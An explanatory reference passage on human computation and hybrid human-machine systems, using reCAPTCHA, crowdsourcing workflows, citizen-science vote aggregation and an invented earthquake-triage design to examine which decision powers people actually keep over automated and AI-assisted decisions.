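# Human computation and hybrid human-machine systems as a way to keep people in control of AI decisions

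## What human computation is and why it was proposed as a way to keep people in control

Human computation is the design of information-processing systems in which people carry out some of the steps. Software splits up a job, gives people the parts it cannot do, collects their answers and assembles a result. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people give problems to machines. The people may be paid workers, volunteers, players of an online game, or website visitors who came for something else. A hybrid system is one in which people and AI models both contribute judgments to the same result. "Human in the loop" is a much looser label for any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process, and critics object that it doesn't specify what the person can change.

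Researchers took up human computation because computers could not read bad print or recognise what was in a photograph. About a decade later, some of them were also recommending it as a way to keep people in control. They argued that if people keep doing part of a system's work, they also keep control of its goals and difficult judgments, which they might lose to an AI that acts on its own.

### reCAPTCHA

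A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, typically a line of distorted letters to read and type. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *Science*, 2008) estimated that people were typing more than 100 million of these a day. At a few seconds each, that took hundreds of thousands of hours a day and produced nothing. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-workers built the reCAPTCHA system to use this effort to digitise old books and newspapers.

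Two programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text, first read the same scan. The system marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed on it or if it was missing from an English dictionary. On older pages with faded ink, OCR failed on about a fifth of the words. A website visitor then saw two distorted words in random order. One was a suspicious word, and the other was a control word for which the system already had the correct reading. Typing the control word correctly gave evidence that the visitor was human and a reason to trust their answer for the suspicious word.

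reCAPTCHA counted each human answer as one vote and each of two OCR programs' guesses as half a vote, so it was already a hybrid system in a small way. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two visitors settled a word if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs. Three visitors who agreed with each other but with neither program also settled it, and the word then became a control word. If six visitors asked for a different pair of words before any reading had won, the system discarded the word as unreadable. About 68% of the words needed only two human answers.

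To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, the team had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles from five years between 1860 and 1970, 24,080 words in all. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, and standard OCR got 83.5%. The professionals' transcripts contained 189 errors before correction, not many fewer than reCAPTCHA's 216. The professionals could see each word in its sentence, while the website visitors could not. In its first year, the system deciphered over 440 million suspicious words, which the team estimated was equivalent to more than 17,600 books. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. *Teaching computers to read* (von Ahn and Cathcart, 2009) announced that Google planned to use it for fraud protection as well as for its book and newspaper scanning.

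### From a thesis to a research field

The term "human computation" in its modern sense goes back to a doctoral thesis, *Human computation* (von Ahn, 2005), which proposed using human processing power on "problems that computers cannot yet solve". An early application was von Ahn's ESP Game, an online game whose players improve image search by labeling images with keywords. In a talk also titled *Human Computation*, von Ahn reported that many people played it for more than 40 hours a week.

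By 2011, human computation had enough competing definitions for Quinn and Bederson to survey them in *Human Computation*. They found two conditions that most of the literature shared: the problem must be computational, so that computers might someday solve it unaided, and the system must direct the people. They excluded Wikipedia under the second condition because its contributors choose which articles to write, and a computer that was free to choose its tasks would no longer be a computer. Both conditions are discouraging for anyone who hopes human computation will keep people in charge, since computers may eventually replace the people, and the system directs the work in the meantime.

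In June 2014, researchers, companies, funding agencies and policy makers met for three days to draw up a research agenda. The resulting report, *A U.S. Research Roadmap for Human Computation* (Michelucci, Shanley and colleagues, 2015), started from the premise that nobody knew how to build machines with the cognitive skills that many social problems demand. Its main example was Foldit, an online puzzle game whose players had worked out within weeks the structure of a viral protein that researchers had long failed to solve. Attempts to repeat such successes had given mixed results, which the report attributed partly to the unpredictability of human behaviour. It listed as open questions how best to divide labour between people and machines, what differences in power would arise among those involved, and how to keep participation meaningful and dignified.

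The organisers also gave one group at the workshop permission to "do evil". That group designed an attack in which bots and willing troublemakers plant falsehoods in a social network, gullible users pass them on, and the attackers watch the results and adjust the attack. The participants called this "disinformation engineering".

### The Michelucci and Dickinson proposal

Pietro Michelucci and Janis Dickinson made the case to a wider readership in *Science*. Michelucci had chaired the workshop and directs the Human Computation Institute in Virginia, and Dickinson was then director of citizen science at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. In *The power of crowds* (Michelucci and Dickinson, 2016), they presented reCAPTCHA, which had by then digitised 13 million *New York Times* articles, as the model of what people and computers could do together, but argued that the field had to move beyond it.

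Most systems of the time split work into microtasks, small separate pieces whose results software then merges. This suits a job such as tracing neurons through thousands of images, but not what planners have long called wicked problems, among which the article counted climate change, disease and geopolitical conflict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can humans and machines work together to tackle 'wicked' challenges?* quotes the article's description of such problems as dynamic, made up of interacting systems, and prone to "nonobvious secondary effects". Financial aid after a natural disaster, for example, can feed corruption that then holds up the relief. An effect like that comes from how the parts of a problem interact, so a vote on each part separately will miss it. *Human Computation and Convergence* (Michelucci, 2016) adds that wicked problems have no agreed formulation and no point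 at which they are finished, and that a remedy that helps an ecosystem may upset a financial market.

Their alternative was a shared online workspace where people would propose ideas, test them in simulation and revise them. Michelucci gave an example in Live Science's *Computers Plus Crowds Could Tackle World's Toughest Problems*. Contributors first name broad classes of solution, such as halting climate change or adapting to it. The software sends "halt climate change" to 100 people to break down, perhaps into biological and physical solutions. It sends each of their proposals to 100 more people, who rate it on several dimensions. Another 100 then divide it further or suggest something concrete, such as painting roofs white to reflect sunlight. Experts can explain difficult points in plain language at any stage.

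The more ambitious part was the simulation. Michelucci imagined a working model of the world, like the game SimCity but a thousand times more detailed, that used live sensor data. He called it a "dynamic Wikipedia" in an interview with Turk in *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*. An engineer could describe an engine, the workspace would simulate it, and other people could test it with new fuels. Nothing on that scale existed, but there were smaller precedents. On the YardMap site, people mapped their gardens and habitats and advised one another, and contributors to the Polymath Project had helped to prove an 80-year-old mathematical theorem.

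Michelucci presented human computation as an alternative to superintelligent machines, and his chapter gives two reasons for not waiting for them. First, experts disagreed about when such machines would arrive, with estimates ranging from a few years away to after 2100. Second, most forecasts assumed that the brain's wiring would be copied in hardware, which depended on biology that nobody yet understood. Both reasons concern timing and feasibility, and AI has since advanced without copying the brain's wiring.

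He made the argument about safety in the interviews. He told Live Science that with people in the system as "both participants and stakeholders", "we can better ensure that we remain in control". He told Turk that the key was to keep the overall goals in human hands, and gave his motto as "always build in a kill switch". The argument is thin as it stands, because he didn't explain in either interview how millions of contributors would agree on the goals, or which of them would control the kill switch.

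Michelucci and Dickinson raised a serious objection themselves, warning that people could design human computation systems to "incite panic, steal information, or manipulate behavior", the danger that the "do evil" group had worked out in 2014. In such a campaign, people take part in almost every step, and the attackers who set its goals are people too. Turk concluded that refusing to trust machines with power means trusting humans with it. Michelucci and Dickinson also wanted contributors protected from exploitation, and they conceded that in most projects a small number of participants did most of the work. The views expressed in a workspace open to millions might therefore come from relatively few people.

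### Two claims that can come apart

The proposal makes two claims, that people can do things machines cannot and that having people in the system keeps it under human control. Michelucci's chapter lists visual perception, linguistic ability, inference, abstraction, world knowledge, sociocultural awareness and creativity as human strengths, and counting, calculation and reliable storage as machine strengths.

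The claim that people can do tasks computers can't depends on the state of technology, and it can stop being true one task at a time. For reCAPTCHA's original task, it stopped being true within six years of the *Science* paper. Google's *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) reported that AI could read even the hardest variant of distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, so the puzzle no longer separated people from programs. Google added image puzzles, but *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (Roy, 2026) explains that the service has moved beyond traditional CAPTCHAs because attackers' software now identifies traffic lights easily.

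Google still sometimes asks for a human, but no longer for the skill that first justified asking. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge for suspicious activity by AI agents, in which a website asks for a human to respond to a QR code. The challenge is meant to prove that a person is present and to make automated fraud unprofitable. It requires no rare human skill, and answering it confirms little more than that someone is there.

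The same separation matters for any hybrid system. In the 2016 TechNewsWorld article *Human Computation May Be Key to Solving World's Wicked Problems*, Michelucci said that human computation is about using people where machines fall short. A designer who includes people only for that reason will have grounds to remove them whenever the machines improve. Michelucci's later work has still focused mainly on ability rather than control. His institute later built Stall Catchers, a game in which volunteers analyse images for Alzheimer's research. In *Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation*, Michelucci, Onac and colleagues (2026) look for a specific gap in what an algorithm can do and bring in human judgment there. If people are kept in a system for the sake of control, the design has to give them something to control, whether or not they do the task better than the machine.

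### Three powers of control

From here on, this reference uses its own division of control into three powers. The first is the power to decide individual cases, which people have if their judgment settles the outcome and could have settled it differently. The second is the power to set the goals and rules, which determine what the system is for, what counts as a right answer, which cases reach a person, and how much each vote counts. The third is the power to stop the system or change it once it is running. Different people may hold each power, as they did in reCAPTCHA.

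| Power | Visitor typing the words | Operators of reCAPTCHA | Michelucci and Dickinson's workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide individual cases | One vote among several on a single word | Only through the voting rule | Contributors rate and revise one another's proposals |
| Set goals and rules | None | Chose the texts, the vote weights and the 2.5-vote threshold | Held by "humans", with no account of which ones |
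| Stop or change the system | None, beyond asking for another pair of words | Full | A kill switch, with no named holder |

Most of the visitors did not know that they were transcribing books, according to *Using our powers for good* (Yong, 2008), and Michelucci's own chapter says that they contributed "unwittingly". Hundreds of millions of them took part, but they controlled almost nothing. Their accuracy did not give them control, because the 99.1% score measures only how often the output matched a checked transcript. It would have been the same if the operators had used the text for a purpose that every visitor opposed. An editor who overrules a correct reading and prints the wrong word has still exercised the first power, even though the text is worse. People can also have control without doing any of the work, since the operators held the second and third powers whether or not they transcribed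 anything themselves.

Quinn and Bederson excluded Wikipedia from human computation because its contributors decide what to write about, which gives them much of the second power. Michelucci and Dickinson called it perhaps the best-known example of human computation. Their hopes for human control depend on this wider definition, because under the narrower one contributors work to someone else's plan.

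People who work more closely with an AI don't necessarily have more control over it. In *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Prakash and Mathewson (2020) treat how tightly people and AI are coupled and which of them is dominant as separate dimensions. One example is Bolt, which predicts the situations it will soon face and collects crowd workers' responses in advance, so that it can act on them within milliseconds. People and software both contribute heavily, but they class the AI as dominant because it chooses which situations the workers see and in what order. They contrast Bolt with LookOut, a loosely coupled assistant that reads a user's email and suggests calendar appointments, but leaves the final decision to the user.

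## Choosing which parts of a decision people should make

To give people control, a designer has to choose which parts of a decision they make. Specifying only that a human makes the final decision leaves open who gathers the facts, who draws up the options and what happens if the human does nothing.

Suppose that after an earthquake, a city agency has to judge from photographs which of 10,000 buildings are unsafe. It has an AI model that detects damage, several thousand online volunteers and six structural engineers. The photographs show only the outside of each building, so "unsafe" here means that the agency closes the building until an engineer can visit.

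### Four steps, each with its own degree of automation

The standard way to break up such a decision comes from "A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation" (2000), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They separated four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each step.

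They built on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Further up, it offers options, then recommends one, then acts on its recommendation if a person approves. One level above that, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

In the earthquake example, drones on a fixed route could gather the photographs with almost no human help. The model might mark cracks and leaning walls, but the engineers would assess them. An engineer could then decide whether to close the building, and software could send the notice. This system would be highly automated at the first and last steps and much less so in between.

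The settings affect one another. If the engineers work from the model's list of suspect buildings, they can reject a building on it, but they will never consider one that the model left off. They would seem to have full control of the choice, but the model would already have made part of it in the analysis step.

The four steps also take the goal as given. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) reports David Kaber's argument that the older scales did not describe autonomous agents that can form their own objectives. A designer should therefore add a step before the other four, in which someone defines "unsafe" and decides how many sound buildings the agency will close to avoid missing a dangerous one. If an AI agent wrote those criteria, the engineers could approve every closure by hand and still be pursuing a goal the agent had set.

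### What happens if the person does nothing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humanwashing* that levels of automation usually differ in who goes first and who has to act. The machine may make its suggestion before or after the person has made their own judgment. It may act unless someone stops it, or only when someone tells it to. These arrangements give people very different amounts of control.

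If an engineer needs three minutes to judge a building from its photographs, judging all 10,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or more than ten working days for the six engineers.

Suppose the software carries out each of the model's verdicts after one working day unless an engineer objects. The engineers can look at 960 buildings in that day, so the model's verdict stands for the other 9,040, which nobody has considered. The engineers didn't make those 9,040 decisions, even though they could have stopped any of them.

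If the software acts only on approval, no building closes without an engineer's agreement. But people stay in dangerous buildings until an engineer reaches their case, which puts the engineers under pressure to hurry, and people are prone to accept what a machine recommends. At ten seconds a building, six engineers could approve all 10,000 verdicts in under five hours. Each verdict would be recorded as approved by a human, just as if the engineers had studied it.

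The engineer can also judge first and see the model's answer afterwards. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) explains that people who see an AI recommendation first tend to anchor on it and then look for information that confirms or contradicts it. An engineer who has already recorded a verdict can treat the model's answer as a second opinion. This order takes the full 500 hours, plus the time spent on disagreements, so the agency might reserve it for schools, hospitals and large apartment blocks.

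A more complicated arrangement divides the cases between the person and the model. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems in which a person accepts or rejects each of the model's answers, systems in which an "orchestrator" assigns each case to either the person or the model, and systems in which both revise their reasoning in turns. The paper presents each type as giving people more control than the last. That is doubtful for the second type, because the orchestrator is itself software. In the paper's example of an online forum, moderators would never see the messages that the orchestrator gave to the model, so they would lose the power to decide those cases. They would gain control elsewhere only if they also set the orchestrator's rule.

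Adding a person to a decision can reduce the protection of the people it affects. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that adds a reviewer with no real influence may not have to provide those protections.

### Whether high automation and human control can coexist

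In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and argues that good design can achieve high levels of both. He rejects the trade-off implied by a single scale from human control to full automation, on which more of one means less of the other. He also quotes Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published levels of automation "more seriously than were expected".

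One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but users see the picture before they take it, can touch the screen to move the focus, and can edit the result. Another is a pump that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. Adding sensors that choose the dose increases automation, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, adds software that adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and has hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

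He doesn't recommend high levels of both everywhere. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against excess in either direction. Boeing left MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, out of the 737 MAX's manual and did not train pilots to override it. Unlimited human control is also dangerous because a person can make a fatal mistake, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

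The most serious objection is Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. She cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had significant difficulty understanding and working with the automation. People also misjudge their own attention. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she describes, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

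In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) object that Shneiderman's framework relies on people to monitor the automation and step in occasionally, which they do badly because of boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. For example, the driver of a highly automated car may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and steer. Shneiderman concedes that vigilance and fading skills remain difficult questions, and that the field still needs objective measures of control.

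Both sides are right about their own examples. The camera user says what they want, sees the result at once and can try again, while the driver has to wait for a rare failure that may be impossible to undo. High automation and human control can therefore coexist when people give directions in advance or can inspect a result and reverse it in time, but they conflict when control means watching a machine that almost always works.

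The earthquake agency has a better case for automatic closures that engineers can reverse than for automatic clearances that they are supposed to monitor. Closing a sound building causes hardship, but an engineer can reopen it the next day. If the agency leaves a dangerous building open and it collapses, nobody can undo the mistake.

### Splitting a task for a crowd

Unlike the engineers in the example, who can take in a whole case, crowd workers usually see only a piece of one, so the designer has to decide how to divide it. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) worked out how to do this for editing. The system let Microsoft Word users send passages to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Its Shortn tool shortened text, Crowdproof corrected it, and the Human Macro passed on any other request the writer put into words.

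The team had dealt with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks for the project, and estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One of them, given a paragraph full of errors to proofread, inserted a single character. Others did too much. One was supposed to reword a phrase but put ten alternative adjectives into the sentence, making it ungrammatical. Workers also added mistakes, such as changing a text to describe *Of Mice and Men* as a movie.

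Bernstein and colleagues responded with a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, which gives each stage to a different set of workers:

1. **Find.** Several workers independently mark places in the text that need attention. The software keeps the places on which enough of them agree.
2. **Fix.** Other workers each receive a marked place and propose a correction or a shorter wording for it.
3. **Verify.** A final set of workers votes on the proposals and removes those that are wrong.

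A lazy worker at the Fix stage can't pick the easiest error, and an overeager one can't rewrite the whole paragraph, because other people have already chosen the passage to fix. Voters who didn't write the fix can then reject it if it introduces a new mistake.

According to *Reflection on "Soylent"*, a set of university course notes on the evaluation, Shortn shortened texts to 78–90% of their original length, Crowdproof caught errors with 67% accuracy, and workers correctly understood 88% of the custom requests. AcaWiki's *Soylent*, another summary, describes the results as largely successful but uneven enough to need the author's review. The interface let writers choose which passages to send, set the length with a slider, and pick from the suggested corrections or ignore them. Writers kept all three powers of control over their text, while workers voted on small parts of it.

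Splitting a task into steps doesn't guarantee that people will do any of them. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to apply crowdsourcing techniques to chains of language model calls, in which each call does one step. A designer could keep the three stages of Find-Fix-Verify and have a model do each one.

### When the steps don't fit the problem

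A fixed procedure also requires its designer to know in advance which steps the work will need. Daniela Retelny and colleagues argued that this fails for complex work, where goals change and people have to adapt to unplanned events. *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021), 1cademy's notes on their study, adds that structure was still important to the work, so a design has to balance it with flexibility.

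A volunteer in the earthquake example might notice that an undamaged house stands below a slope that has begun to slide. If the web page offers only "damaged" and "undamaged", the accurate answer is "undamaged", and the volunteer has no way to report the slope. Adding more volunteers would make that answer more reliable, but they couldn't report the slope either.

One reply to the objection is to let the crowd plan and revise its own workflow. According to study notes in 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, this succeeded when the requester, the person who wanted the work done, edited the crowd's plan and gave feedback. Without that input, workers had to plan with a limited understanding of what the requester wanted. Another approach is the flash organisation, a temporary organisation of online workers that can rearrange itself as the work proceeds. Such organisations have worked on product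 design, software development and game production.

This evidence supports flexibility but not a crowd that runs itself. That is a problem for Michelucci and Dickinson's proposed workspace, where contributors would break down problems such as climate change. A crowd editing a document can ask the requester what they meant, but climate change has no single requester, and contributors who revise the plan are also setting goals. The earthquake agency has an easier task. It can add a "something else is wrong" button, and an engineer can read the reports and change the form when a new kind of danger appears.

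### Beta Catchers: people at one weak point

A designer can also look for the one step where software fails and give people only that step. Michelucci and colleagues took this approach in June 2026 with Beta Catchers, a citizen-science project in development. Its volunteers mark lesions related to Alzheimer's disease in microscope images of brain tissue. In a pilot study, the project needed 30 volunteers per image to match experts.

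The team traced this number to the step that combines the volunteers' marks. An algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest marks by different volunteers if they are closer than a threshold distance. Because the algorithm doesn't examine the tissue, it can merge marks on two small neighbouring lesions or count two marks at opposite edges of one large lesion as two lesions, and no single threshold prevents both mistakes.

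The proposed repair uses two distance thresholds and sends people only the doubtful pairs of marks, which fall between them. For cored plaques, which are small and roughly circular, the software merges marks up to 15 pixels apart and keeps them separate if they are at least 30 pixels apart. For cerebral amyloid angiopathies, which are larger, the upper threshold is 80 pixels. A volunteer sees each doubtful pair on the tissue and clicks "same" or "different".

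The team set these thresholds using 300 pairs of marks that it labelled by hand. In the pilot data, the thresholds were enough to settle 99.2% of the plaque pairs and 85.5% of the angiopathy pairs without a person. The error rates were about 0% for plaques and 0.7% for angiopathy, but the team measured them on the same 300 pairs it used to choose the thresholds, so new images may produce more errors.

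In a simulation on the pilot data, people had to judge about 17 pairs per image with 30 volunteers and about 5 with 10. At six seconds a pair, judging would take under two minutes per image. Each volunteer would also spend about a minute marking the image, so the total time per image would be 31.7 minutes with 30 volunteers and 10.5 minutes with 10.

The reduction from 30 volunteers to about 10 is a projection. If contributors' errors are independent, the variance of the combined result is V/m, where m is the number of volunteers and V is a constant. The team assumes that wrong merging decisions cause about two thirds of the variance at 30 volunteers. If human judgment removed that part, V would fall to V/3, and 10 volunteers would give a variance of (V/3)/10 = V/30, the same as 30 volunteers give now.

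In the pilot data, variability falls at close to the predicted rate as groups grow. But any source of independent error would produce that pattern, so it doesn't establish that merging causes two thirds of the variance. The projection also assumes that volunteers will judge the pairs about as well as the team did. A planned pilot will test whether smaller groups can match experts and whether volunteers find the new task engaging. Engagement matters because AI can leave volunteers with tasks that are too simple or too complex, a risk described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024).

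This design is a promising way to save effort, but it gives people little control, since the volunteers answer one narrow question and the researchers set the thresholds. Michelucci and colleagues call the human step a "scaffold" because the volunteers' answers could later train software to replace them.

### The earthquake system, step by step

The agency can now combine these methods. The design below is invented, but projects with similar aims exist. Fortson and colleagues mention the Planetary Response Network as an example of citizen science for disaster relief.

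| Step | Who does it | Which powers it gives or removes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Engineers define "unsafe"; the agency's director decides how to weigh wrongful closures against missed dangers | Gives both the power to set goals and rules; volunteers have no part in it |
| Gather information | Drones photograph streets that officials select; volunteers answer "same building?" when software can't match two photographs | Officials gain some power over the rules, since a building off the route gets no decision; volunteers settle only the match |
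| Analyse it | Volunteers and the model mark damage separately, and neither has access to the other's marks | Volunteers supply evidence but can't decide a case |
| Choose | A rule closes buildings where both find severe damage and leaves open those where neither finds any; engineers judge the rest | Engineers decide the cases that reach them and lose the power to decide the others individually |
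| Act | Software sends closure notices at once; an engineer can lift any closure | Engineers regain power over individual closures, but only after the event |
| Stop or change the system | A named duty officer can suspend automatic decisions; engineers can revise the volunteers' form | Gives the officer the power to stop the system and the engineers the power to change part of it |

Suppose the rule leaves 2,000 buildings for the six engineers. Reviewing them would take 100 hours in total, or about two working days, compared with more than ten for the full set. The other 8,000 buildings would get an outcome without an engineer looking at them. The agency's control over those outcomes would depend on the quality of the rule. The most dangerous errors would be among the buildings that stay open because neither the volunteers nor the model saw damage.

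The buildings' residents have none of the three powers in this version. The agency could give them the right to demand an engineer's visit, which would let them reopen their own case but not change the rule used to decide it.

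## Collecting and combining the judgments of many people

When several people judge the same case, the system needs an aggregation rule to combine their answers into one. reCAPTCHA, for example, accepted a reading once it had 2.5 votes. The earthquake agency needs one verdict on each building from its thousands of volunteers. The rule it chooses affects how often that verdict is right and how much each volunteer's opinion counts.

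### Majority voting and independent errors

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose seven volunteers look at a building and each of them is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least four of them are. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct answers are 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%, so the majority is right 96.7% of the time, compared with 80% for a single volunteer.

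Kashima, Oyama and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) that majority voting helps only if the voters are right reasonably often. If each of seven voters were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 29% of the time, and it would be better to ask one person.

The calculation also requires independent errors, meaning that one volunteer's mistake about a building doesn't make another's more likely. But a shadow across a crack can mislead everyone who sees the photograph. Such correlated errors limit what a larger crowd can correct. If the errors of every pair of voters have correlation *r*, *m* voters reduce the variance of the average answer only as much as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent voters would. With *r* at 0.2, ten voters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, thirty to 4.4, and a million to just under five.

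The design of a task can also introduce correlated errors. Kashima and colleagues describe an experiment in which the image a crowd worker had just labelled influenced their label for the next one. If all the volunteers see the photographs in the same order, this influence may bias their labels in the same direction, so the agency should shuffle the photographs for each volunteer.

### Weighting votes by reliability

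A majority vote gives a careless volunteer as much influence as a careful one. The agency can measure each volunteer's accuracy by mixing in gold-standard items, which are cases whose right answer it already knows. It can then give more weight to the votes of volunteers who do well on them.

When few correct answers are known, software can estimate the right answers and the contributors' reliability together, using a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It was first used in medicine to get a more reliable diagnosis from several doctors' opinions. In outline, the software starts with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority's. It compares each contributor's answers with these to estimate how often that person is right, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to reliable contributors. The new answers change the reliability estimates,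 so the software repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

The weakness of this method is that it rates contributors by their agreement with one another. If most of them share a mistake, the software counts the mistake as correct and lowers the rating of anyone who avoided it.

### SWAP: updating a probability after each vote

The citizen-science project Space Warps developed a method, the Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP), that uses gold-standard items and also determines when a case has had enough votes. Its volunteers searched telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant objects into arcs or multiple images. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) report in *Space Warps* that about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images in eight months.

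The gold-standard items in Space Warps were images with a simulated lens added and images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. They made up two in five of the images a new volunteer saw, and this share fell to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. The website immediately told volunteers whether they had classified these images correctly, so the items trained volunteers as well as testing them.

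SWAP keeps a two-by-two table of reliability for each volunteer. Suppose a volunteer in the earthquake example has seen 20 buildings that engineers know to be unsafe and called 16 of them unsafe. The same volunteer has seen 30 buildings known to be safe and called 3 of them unsafe. The table is then:

| | Building is unsafe | Building is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer says "unsafe" | 80% | 10% |
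| Volunteer says "safe" | 20% | 90% |

The volunteer catches 80% of unsafe buildings (their sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of safe ones (their specificity). A single accuracy score would not distinguish a volunteer who misses unsafe buildings from one who raises false alarms.

Each building also has a probability of being unsafe, which starts at a prior value. If the agency expects one building in five to be unsafe, the prior is 0.2. After each vote, the software updates the probability with Bayes' rule. If the first volunteer says "unsafe", the new probability is

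(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67.

The top of the fraction is the chance that the building is unsafe and the volunteer says so. The bottom adds the chance that the building is safe and the volunteer raises a false alarm. A second "unsafe" vote from an equally reliable volunteer raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.94. If a third volunteer, just as reliable, says "safe", the probability falls to 0.78.

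One "safe" vote does not cancel one "unsafe" vote because these volunteers miss a fifth of the dangerous buildings but wrongly flag only a tenth of the safe ones. Each "unsafe" vote therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (0.8/0.1), while each "safe" vote divides them by only 4.5 (0.9/0.2). If a volunteer says "unsafe" equally often for dangerous and safe buildings, their votes don't change the odds. Space Warps gave new volunteers this neutral rating until they had classified some gold-standard items. A volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the software can reverse every answer.

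SWAP closes a case when its probability crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Space Warps started each image at a probability of 2 in 10,000, because lenses are rare. It counted an image as a likely lens if the probability rose above 0.95 and discarded it if the probability fell below 1 in 10 million, which typically took about 10 classifications. The earthquake agency might choose thresholds of 0.99 and 0.01. Three "unsafe" votes in a row would then close a building's case at 0.992, and three "safe" votes would close it at 0.003. Cases that divide the volunteers would stay open for more votes.

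Setting these thresholds means judging how much risk is acceptable. If 2,000 of the 10,000 buildings are unsafe, a volunteer with 80% sensitivity misses any given one with probability 0.2, and three independent volunteers all miss it with probability 0.008. On average, 16 unsafe buildings would therefore get a "safe" verdict from their first three votes. A lower threshold would catch more of them but take up more of the volunteers' time. Whoever sets the threshold is setting the rules, and so are the engineers who label the gold-standard items. A volunteer who disagrees with those labels loses influence, even when the labels are wrong.

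In Space Warps, weighting made a large difference. SWAP detected about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with the same fixed reliability for every volunteer, detection stayed below 80% in the first round and below 60% in the harder second round. However, the team had left out simulated lenses that were difficult to see, so it expected volunteers to find a somewhat smaller share of the real ones. It also conceded that the votes may not have been strictly independent, because volunteers could read other people's opinions of an image on the project's forum before classifying it.

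### A test on Galaxy Zoo

In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) tested whether SWAP could have saved effort in Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classified galaxies by shape. They replayed votes already collected on the project's opening question, whether a galaxy is smooth and rounded or has features such as a disk. Their gold-standard items were 3,496 galaxies that professional astronomers had labelled.

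With the votes from 92 days of the project, SWAP settled 226,124 galaxies, and its answers agreed with the project's original labels 95.7% of the time. If a galaxy needs 30 votes to count as finished, the original project finished about 48,000 in the same period. SWAP needed a median of 9 votes per galaxy. In a simulation where all volunteers had the same average reliability, so that no one's vote carried extra weight, the median was 30. (The team then added a machine classifier, which raised the speed further.)

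SWAP did better than a uniform cut in votes would have, because it closed easy cases quickly and left difficult ones open. Stopping the original project at ten votes per galaxy would have used about as many votes in total as SWAP did, but the resulting majorities would have matched the full project's labels less than 90% of the time. SWAP worked from crude information about the volunteers, half of whom had classified only one or two gold-standard items.

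Weighting also introduced a new kind of mistake, because two votes from highly rated volunteers could close a case, and occasionally they were wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of votes as well as a threshold. The earthquake agency should do the same, since people could die if a building is misjudged.

The 95.7% figure measures SWAP's agreement with labels from an earlier crowd. Those labels were majority votes, typically from about 44 people per galaxy, and some votes were nearly even. If people are evenly divided over a galaxy, the share of 40 votes that go to "smooth" will fall outside the range from 42% to 57% about a third of the time by chance. Most of the disagreements between SWAP and the original labels involved galaxies with nearly even votes, and SWAP may have been right about some of them.

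Agreement can also hide errors. SWAP used many of the same votes that had produced the original labels, so a mistake that most volunteers made would appear in both results and count as a success. A galaxy's distance was already known to affect how people classify it, and the project's catalogue includes vote shares corrected for this bias, but the test used the uncorrected shares. The earthquake agency could check its crowd's judgments more reliably by sending engineers to inspect a random selection of buildings in person.

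That check is possible because a building either is or isn't sound. Where people disagree about values, there may be no right answer to estimate, so some systems look for proposals that people in opposing groups support.

### When voters copy the same chatbot

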